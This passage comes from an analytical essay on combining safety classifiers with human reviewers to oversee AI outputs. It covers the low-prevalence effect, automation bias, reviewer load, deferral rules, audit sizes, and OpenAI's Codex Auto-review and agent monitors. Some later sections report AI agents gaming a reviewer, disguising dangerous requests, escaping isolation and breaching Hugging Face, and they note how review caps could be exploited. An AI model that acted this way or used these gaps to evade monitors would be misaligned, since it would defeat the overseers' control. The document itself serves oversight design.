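rate of exchange = (1 − ch) / ((1 − t)h) + (c/h) × dh/dt

Here dh/dt is the change in reviewers' recall, in points, for each extra point of classifier recall. With the 80% classifier, the first term is 3.1 and c/h is 0.78. If reviewers lose one point for every point the classifier gains, the rate falls to 2.3, and if they gain one, it rises to 3.9. Most of the evidence about which is more likely comes from other kinds of work, such as baggage screening and medicine.

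### Rare targets

In a simulated baggage-screening task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Training doesn't prevent it, since radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts miss rates at up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these figures also reflect how hard the targets are to see.

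Reviewers who check only the outputs a classifier passes see harm less often. Without a classifier, one output in 100 is harmful, compared with about one in 490 of those the 80% classifier passes and about one in 980 of those the 90% classifier passes. Under flag-then-review, reviewers see harm more often, because 45% of the 80% classifier's flags are right. The same classifier could therefore make people better at confirming flags and worse at finding the harmful outputs it missed.

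The size of the effect for text is uncertain, because reading differs from searching an image and the 2005 experiment did not test prevalence below 1%. But if reviewers' recall fell to 70%, as it did in that experiment at 1% prevalence, the operator would do better buying the 90% classifier and stopping review.

Researchers have struggled to remove the effect. Wolfe's group later tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Searchers found more of the rare targets only when they were given short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

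In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement without extra false alarms. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials and, depending on the group, in half or all of 50 added trials with feedback. In further experiments, the gain came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback, and it applied mainly to targets that resembled the added ones.

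An operator can try something similar by leaving flagged outputs among those that reviewers read. With the 80% classifier, this raises the share of harmful outputs from one in 490 to one in 100 and adds less than 2% to the amount they read. But the benefit may be small, because the harmful outputs a classifier catches may look quite different from the ones it misses.

### Harder cases and more time for each

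A classifier that settles the easy cases leaves people with the hard ones. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI decided every claim where its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 of 1,918 to people. Majority votes among people working without AI help were right on 80.6% of all the claims but only 71.3% of those 280. People still did better on them than the AI, which was right on 60.5%. An operator who had measured the same reviewers on the full set of claims would have overestimated their accuracy on the ones left to them by nine points.

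Telling people that the AI has declined to judge a case can also affect their decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful AI predictions partly protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, found that people became more accurate when they learned the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. An operator can't tell from these two results how its own reviewers would respond. The clinicians' result matters more to an operator with a fixed limit on misses, because a false negative in output review is a harmful output that gets through.

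Reviewers with fewer cases can spend longer on each, which might raise their recall. If the operator in the example moved from the 80% to the 85% classifier and kept all its reviewer hours, each review could last three minutes instead of two. But the number of reviews needed falls only in proportion to the rise in recall, so longer reviews save money only if recall rises by a larger percentage than review time. Reviewers who already catch 80% can improve by at most 25%, too little to justify 50% more time. Reviewers who catch 40% have much more room to improve. Where even full review can't meet the limit, extra time could be worth a very high cost.

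Jain and colleagues' data hint that reviewers are more accurate when they take more time. In the first round, raters working without AI help judged about 25 claims an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, raters from the same pool averaged 13 claims an hour across groups with and without AI help, and those without help were right 82.7% of the time. But the raters had also had more practice by then, and the study did not separate the effects of time and practice. People also may not use extra time to look more carefully, since forced delays failed in the visual-search experiments.

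### Relying on the classifier

Reviewers may also trust a classifier too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested this in *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), using reasoning problems designed to tempt people into a wrong first answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

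*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* covers three experiments on people's use of a chatbot, with 1,372 participants in total. People who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had made mistakes.

AI errors can also mislead experts who have learned about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for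 diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The trial can't show how much of that difference was due to automation bias. The comparison group received correct advice, so the other physicians both received misleading advice and went without useful help. Shaw and Nave's study is stronger evidence on this point because it included people who had no AI.

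People are also less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels that an AI had suggested. They revised fewer wrong labels when they had to supply a correction, and participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A review tool that lets people approve an output with one click but asks for a written reason to block it could have the same effect.

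When either the classifier or a reviewer can stop an output, a reviewer who knows that the classifier has passed it may treat this as advice that it is safe. An operator can avoid this by hiding the classifier's decision while still showing reviewers any facts the classifier has gathered. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right on 79.3% of the claims that the AI had judged correctly, against 71.3% for unaided raters. On claims the AI had judged wrongly, they did no worse than unaided raters. But this benefit disappeared in the later round, when the raters had more practice, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those with no help. An operator therefore needs to test the review screen again as its reviewers gain experience.

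Bonuses combined with feedback can also reduce reliance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. They still accepted most of it, and because they received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide in real oversight, because nobody knows the right answer to most cases at the time of review.

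### More outputs per reviewer

Classifiers often arrive with AI systems that produce more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

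| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that received a human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So when the load doubled, almost all the extra human review consisted of silent approvals.

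The number of comments is an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting. But if only reviews with comments caught problems, the average human review would have become about 30% less effective, and reviewers in the worked example would catch 56% of the harmful outputs they read instead of 80%. An operator who measures coverage but not recall would not notice the drop, because coverage includes inattentive readings as well as careful ones.

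The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention, or reviewers may have been finding little with much of that attention. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they studied only one company. They recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, but they tested neither recommendation.

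The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that had no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

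Doubling a reviewer's load over months and lengthening a single session may both reduce attention. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 requests. Limiting the number of cases per session could plausibly help with long sessions, but it does not reduce the load over months unless the operator also hires more people or reviews fewer outputs.

### Losing practice

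People who stop doing a task because AI does it may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

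Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the first period and 22.4% of 648 in the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, puts the 95% confidence interval for the fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors' recall fell by about 21%. The same relative fall would lower reviewers' recall in the worked example from 80% to 63%, and the operator would need about 53,000 reviews a day alongside the 85% classifier instead of 41,667.

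But the study was not randomized, and it covered only the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for other reasons. Doctors may also have used the AI only for some kinds of patients, which would make the patients examined without it in the second period a different group from those in the first.

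A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

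| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The trial followed the same doctors over a longer period, which makes it better suited than the Polish study to detecting a lasting loss. But it was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five percentage points. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors, though Pedersen and colleagues' results are also compatible with no loss.

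AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with it later did better on their own, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In these colonoscopy studies, the doctors examined every patient themselves, even while using AI. A reviewer whose work a classifier takes over completely gets no such practice, so the results may understate the risk to reviewers' skills.

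*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that people who oversee AI should regularly do the work without it, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. It reports no trial of the idea. The study by Pedersen and colleagues roughly approximates one, since its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, but it had no comparison group that used AI continuously. Rotating reviewers in this way would also give an operator current measurements of what they can do without the classifier.

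### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers may still have the skill to catch harmful outputs but no reason to make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argue that motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they reason that when errors are rare, people must work hard at reviewing outputs that are almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply.

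Suppose that checking an output carefully costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and raises the chance of catching it, if it is wrong, by 0.8. The operator pays a bonus for each catch. If 10% of outputs are wrong, careful checking produces an extra catch 8% of the time, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make the effort worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, it must be at least $125:

bonus = effort cost / (share of outputs that are wrong × increase in the chance of a catch)

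In the worked example, about 0.15% of the outputs that the 85% classifier passes are harmful, and the bonus would have to be about $820. Even a reviewer who carefully checks 180 of these outputs a day would earn it only about once every four and a half working days.

A larger bonus does not necessarily raise the total cost. If careless reviewers catch nothing, the operator pays an average of $1 in bonuses per output at either error rate, because the $125 bonus is ten times as large but paid a tenth as often. The cost rises much more if the operator can't identify catches and has to reward good outcomes instead. That bonus must be just as large, because careful checking changes the outcome just as rarely, but the operator pays it for nearly every output.

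| Share of outputs that are wrong | Bonus needed | Average cost per output, paid per catch | Average cost per output, paid per good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $1 | $12.25 |
| 1% | $125 | $1 | $124.75 |

Paying for catches is therefore much cheaper, but someone must confirm that each catch is real. It also tempts reviewers to object to everything unless they are penalized for false alarms. Reviewers may also demand higher pay because rare bonuses make their income unpredictable. Mixing in planted test cases would allow a smaller bonus per catch, since reviewers would have more to catch.

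Bastani and Cachon's argument is theoretical, and experiments on incentives give mixed results. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, identify the usual way of rewarding people as a cause of overreliance on AI advice. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. Performance pay made no measurable difference in *Bias in the Loop*, possibly because participants were already trying hard. Money helps only if lack of effort is the problem, and it can't make reviewers notice something they don't know how to recognize.

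There is also some evidence that better AI makes people less careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. According to that summary, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Bastani and Cachon suggest that a firm could rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. In the worked example, dropping human review is better once the 90% classifier costs less than a mix of classifiers and reviewers who have stopped paying attention.

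They also see value in an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Suppose 1% of all outputs are wrong, but nearly all the errors fall in one tenth of the traffic, and reviewers can recognize which tenth. About 10% of the outputs there are then wrong, so a $12.50 bonus is enough to make careful checking worthwhile for that tenth, and the operator has little reason to pay for it elsewhere.

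## Choosing which outputs a person sees

When most errors fall in a small part of the traffic, an hour of review is worth far more there than anywhere else. Reviewers in the worked example have mostly picked outputs at random, but the classifier's scores offer a better way to choose. Lowering its threshold far enough to raise recall from 80% to 90% would add 4,060 flags a day, 100 of them right. Suppose the operator leaves the threshold alone and gives those 4,060 borderline outputs to reviewers instead. At two minutes per output and 80% recall, their time has very different returns:

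| Outputs the classifier passes | Number a day | Harmful | Hours of review per harmful output stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 4,060 | 100 | 1.7 |
| All others | 94,150 | 100 | 39 |

Reviewers who read every borderline output stop 80 harmful ones, but 120 still get through. To get that down to the limit of 100, they also have to read about 23,500 of the other outputs the classifier passes, picked at random. That makes about 27,600 reviews a day, less than half of the 61,400 they would need if they picked all the outputs at random.

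### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, L the loss if it gets through, h the reviewers' recall and c the cost of a review. Passing the output unread has an expected cost of pL. Reviewing it costs c, plus p(1 − h)L for the harm that reviewers overlook. Review is the cheaper choice when:

p × L × h > c, or p > c / (L × h)

Suppose a harmful output costs $500, reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs, and a review costs $2, including $1 for reading time and the rest for supervision and software. A review is then worth its cost if the output has more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful, since 2 / (500 × 0.8) = 0.005. About 2.5% of the borderline outputs are harmful, so reviewing one prevents an average of $9.85 in losses. Only 0.11% of the others are harmful, so reviewing one of those prevents an average of 42 cents in losses, which is less than the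 $2 cost.

An operator who only wanted to minimise costs would therefore review just the borderline outputs and accept 120 misses a day. Getting below 100 means paying $2 each for further reviews that save 42 cents each, or about $2,350 for each additional harmful output stopped. An operator who insists on that limit is in effect valuing each harmful output stopped at $2,350 or more, and should check whether the $500 estimate is too low or the limit too strict.

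The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the loss and the share of the classifier's misses that reviewers catch. If the loss is $100,000, the break-even probability falls to one in 40,000, and every output in the example is worth reading. If reviewers catch only 5.2% of the misses, like the testers in Anthropic's study, it rises to 7.7%, and even the borderline outputs are not worth reading.

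### Counting the interruption

Holding an acceptable output for review also delays someone's work. The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use for AI code-review comments subtracts the cost of a false alarm, weighted by its probability. Applied to the decision to hold an output, with f as the cost of holding an acceptable one, it becomes:

p × L × h − c − (1 − p) × f > 0, or p > (c + f) / (L × h + f)

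The break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 1.7% if each needless delay costs $5, and to 2.9% if it costs $10. The borderline outputs stop being worth reviewing when a needless delay costs about $8.

OpenAI's deployment figures give a rough idea of how often its code reviewer is right. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on changes written by people. These are imperfect measures of accuracy because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. If 46% of comments are right, reading one costs $2 and a false alarm costs another $10, showing the comments is worthwhile only if a correct one saves more than about $16 on average. Some correct comments save less than that. The OpenAI team gives the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. During training,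 when no developer has to read the findings, the team accepts a checker that flags too much.

### Handing over the cases the classifier is unsure of

The usual way to choose cases for review is to accept the classifier's high-confidence decisions and send the rest to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems, in which the system leaves a case undecided when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a cut-off. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer undecided cases.

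Under Chow's rule, if a mistake costs 1 and a refusal to decide costs c, a classifier should decide only when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − c. In the example, a $2 review is 0.4% of a $500 loss, so the classifier should pass an output only if the probability that it is acceptable is at least 99.6%. The break-even rule gives a slightly lower threshold, 99.5%, because it also counts the harm that reviewers miss, while Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for each refusal.

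Classifiers only estimate these probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates are wrong. Suppose 1% of one type of output is harmful but the classifier estimates 0.3%. The rule passes all of these outputs, although a $2 review of each would save $4 on average. The paper proposes a separate cut-off for each class, and an operator can do the same for each type of harm if it has enough labelled cases to find where the scores are wrong.

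### Learning what the reviewer is good at

Chow's rule sends the outputs the classifier is least confident about to a reviewer, regardless of whether the reviewer would do better. Suppose an operator can have only one of two outputs reviewed. The classifier is 70% likely to be right about the first, and the reviewer 60%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 98%. Chow's rule sends the first output to the reviewer, which lowers the chance of a correct decision on it from 70% to 60%. Sending the second instead would raise the chance of a correct decision on that output from 90% to 98%.

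Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to make this comparison. It has a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. When all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The training method adds "defer" as one more possible answer and rewards the model for choosing it in cases that the expert got right. This requires the expert's past decisions and the correct answers for those cases.

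Training the classifier and the rejector together can also change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. The expert handles the larger group perfectly, partly by using information the classifier lacks. Training the classifier alone on both groups produces one that fits neither, whereas training it with the rejector lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The equivalent for an oversight classifier would be to focus training on the judgements that people won't be making.

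The drawback is that the rejector learns the habits of particular reviewers. If their recall falls after the classifier takes over part of their work, then until someone retrains the rejector, it keeps sending them cases they no longer handle well.

### When there are not enough hours

The break-even rule assumes that the operator has enough reviewers to check every output the rule selects. If it has only 100 reviewer hours a day, enough for 3,000 reviews, it can't read all 4,060 borderline outputs and has to rank them by the saving per minute of review. Reviewing an output with a 2% chance of being harmful that takes two minutes to read saves $4 a minute. Reviewing one with a 5% chance that takes ten minutes saves only $2 a minute, so the operator should leave it until later, even though it is more likely to be harmful.

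Mozannar and Sontag use "learning with rejection" for the approach that sets a penalty for each case handed over, and "selective classification" for the one that limits the share of cases handed over. The difference matters most when traffic changes. If traffic doubles, the operator reviews twice as many outputs under a penalty, while under a limit the number of reviews stays at 3,000 and the number of borderline outputs left unread rises from 1,060 to 5,120. Someone could exploit the limit to get a harmful output through by first submitting many suspicious but harmless ones.

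The break-even rule is still useful when review hours are limited. As long as a $2 review of the unread output most worth reviewing would save $9.85, the operator loses $7.85 by not reading it and has a reason to hire more reviewers.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues tested confidence-based assignment on a realistic oversight task. People and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it. They compared all the results with labels from high-quality human raters.

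People decided the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, 15% of the total, by majority vote.

| Who decided | Correct | Wrong, out of 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

Giving 15% of the sentences to human raters removed 13% of the AI's errors, and showing the raters the evidence as well raised this to 29%. The 62% cut-off was chosen because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain is slightly overstated, but a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone. Some of the gain credited to the evidence may come from practice, since raters from the same pool later reached 90.3% at the same cut-off without it.

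Human review could not catch the errors the AI was confident about, because people saw only the 280 sentences it was unsure of. The AI was wrong on about 111 of those, which leaves about 125 of its 236 errors unreviewed. Even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, accuracy could not have passed 93.5%. The study's accuracy figure also weights every mistake equally, while an operator with a limit on misses cares mainly about the inaccurate sentences that passed.

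### Confident mistakes

Sending doubtful cases to people worked in Google DeepMind's study because the AI was less confident when it was wrong and because people did better than the AI on the cases they received. Two follow-ups led by Rishub Jain, one of the study's authors, were less successful.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Using confidence to decide whether the model or a person answered each question raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On a subset of questions where it was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, so giving those questions to people would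 have added errors.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a larger test with 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at deception. Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. On another 12.7%, Sonnet was wrong but groups of three people were right, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%, though no real rule came close. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best assignment rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

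People could have corrected Sonnet on about 500 items, but its confidence did not reveal which ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing people the model's three most likely answers did not help either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without the list and 20.6% with it, though the comparison was not randomized.

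Learning to defer can in principle correct a confident mistake, because the rejector can learn that people do better than the classifier on certain kinds of cases, even when the classifier is confident. But it must learn this from past cases with correct labels. If a new kind of harmful output resembles outputs that the classifier has always judged correctly, the rejector has no basis for sending it to a person. The researchers who tested Sonnet also trained some assignment rules on records of whether people or a model had been right, but the gains were inconsistent.

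In the worked example, 100 of the harmful outputs are among the 94,150 that the classifier scores as safest, and no reviewer sees them under either method. An operator can find them only by using information other than the classifier's score, such as the type of action or a user's complaint, or by reading some of the 94,150 at random.

### Auto-review's flow of cases

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex doesn't rely on confidence to choose its cases. It reviews whatever crosses the boundary of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with 10,000 actions from internal use, and caution that the ratios depend on the setting:

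| What happens to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approves it | 713 |
| Auto-review denies it and Codex finds a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Auto-review denies it and Codex stops to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions outside the sandbox. Auto-review avoids 717 of those interruptions, which saves $1,434 if each costs $2. If all seven of its denials were right and it caught about 90% of dangerous actions, as it did in one synthetic test, it would also have approved slightly less than one dangerous action. Auto-review would then be cheaper than manual approval, even by users who never erred, unless a dangerous action cost more than about $1,900.

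The three actions that reach a person are the ones for which Codex found no acceptable alternative, and they are not necessarily the riskiest. The user never has to judge the other four denials. Codex receives the reasons for each denial, which help it find a safer method but could also help it find one that only looks safer. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a session after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

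Hand-written rules also determine what gets reviewed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes company-wide requirements that employees can't override. The rules let common harmless commands through, block or hold specific dangerous ones, and require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Users can still approve a type of action for a whole session, after which actions of that type go ahead without another decision.

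Reviewing actions one at a time can miss a risk that builds up over a session. Suppose each of 30 actions has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful. None reaches the 0.5% break-even point, but the session has about a 3% chance of containing a harmful action. If reading the whole session costs $10, its break-even probability is 2.5%, so the session is worth reviewing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole sessions. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the monitoring system can pause a session if the model appears to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

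### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents, and in March 2026 it published results from the first five months. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had processed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for cases such as a model pursuing a coherent hidden plan.

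If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people saw about 1,000 sessions, or one in 20,000. Reading 1,000 sessions at an hour each takes 1,000 hours, while reading all 20 million at two minutes each would have taken about 670,000 hours.

The number of alerts does not show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others, but this tests it only on incidents that someone noticed. If one in 100,000 of the remaining sessions contained serious misbehaviour, about 200 such sessions would have gone unread. If reading cost $10 a session and caught 80% of these cases, reading every remaining session would be worth the money only if each case caused more than $1.25 million of damage. A very low escalation rate can therefore be sensible for ordinary mistakes but far too low for rare disasters.

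OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a successor with four automated layers before a human responds. The first layer probes the model's internal activations, the second is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, the third is an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag also goes to the reviewing model rather than to a person. Internal Codex traffic goes straight to the reviewing model.

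More layers can't help with activity that never enters the system. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In a real escape in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI produced all these figures itself, and it designed the replay after it knew how the attack had unfolded.

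## The human labels needed to know the error rate

An operator who checks a classifier's flags learns how many of them are wrong, but not how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. In the worked example, people who check all 1,790 of a day's flags find that 800 are right and 990 are wrong. They would find the same whether the day's traffic contained 1,000 harmful outputs, of which the classifier missed 200, or 2,000, of which it missed 1,200. Recall would be 80% in the first case and 40% in the second.

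An operator can't determine a classifier's error rate from its scores alone. Adding up the probabilities of harm that it gives to the outputs it passes estimates how many harmful ones it missed, but only if those probabilities are accurate. If the classifier gives a new kind of harmful output a probability near zero, those outputs add almost nothing to the total. Someone has to check the probabilities against labels from outside the classifier.

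### Labels borrowed from another check

Measuring recall against harm that has already come to light through user complaints, incident reports or ordinary review can give too high a figure. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the classifier blocked 95.8% of the commands that testers blocked, but only 89.0% of all the dangerous commands, because people and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

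Labels from another model have a similar weakness. Wahi acknowledges that people scored only 15 of the 54 software directories used to test an AI judge of code quality. A model calibrated against those people scored the other 39, so the test mostly measured how well models from one family agreed with each other.

Some tests of AI judges use no labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, then swapped the order of the answers and looked for contradictions. More consistent judges tended to do better on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Consistency can therefore be used to compare candidate classifiers without labels, but it doesn't give an error rate, since a classifier that approves everything is also perfectly consistent.

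### Audits that find no harm

The most direct way to measure misses is to draw an audit sample from the outputs the classifier passed and have people label it carefully. If a share p of those outputs is harmful, the chance that n random reviews find no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly:

upper 95% limit on the harm rate = 3/n

So 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is probably no more than 1 in 100. Showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean reviews, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If the sample does contain harm, it has to be larger to support the same claim:

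| Harmful outputs found | Reviews needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The operator has to choose the sample size in advance. If the operator instead extends the sample whenever it contains harm and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, a bad classifier gets several chances to pass by luck.

These figures assume that the labellers recognise all the harm they read. If they catch 80% of it, the operator needs 37,500 clean reviews instead of 30,000. If they catch only 5.2%, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands its classifier had missed, the operator needs about 577,000, so hurried reviewers are a poor source of audit labels.

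The required sample doesn't grow with traffic. A service with 100 million outputs a day needs the same 30,000 clean reviews as one with 100,000, so a large operator has to review a much smaller share of its outputs. A small operator can spread the reviews over a month, but the result is then an average for the month, so a classifier that got worse in the last week might still pass.

In the worked example, the limit of 100 misses a day is about 1 in 1,000 of the outputs the classifier passes. A classifier with exactly 90% recall misses 100 a day, so no audit can show that it misses fewer. A classifier with 95% recall misses 50 a day, and about 19,000 reviews would give the operator a four-in-five chance of showing that it is under the limit. Over 30 days, that is about 635 reviews a day, compared with the 41,667 needed alongside the classifier with 85% recall. Even if each careful label cost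 ten times as much as an ordinary review, measuring the error rate would cost far less here than using people to lower it.

Random review under either-can-stop also provides an audit sample, though its labels are not always good enough. An operator who stops all review loses this sample and has to pay for a separate audit.

### Sampling more where harm is likely

Classifier scores can make an audit more efficient through stratified sampling. The operator groups outputs by score, draws a random sample from each group for labeling, and weights the results by group size. The best allocation takes more labels from groups that are larger or whose labels vary more.

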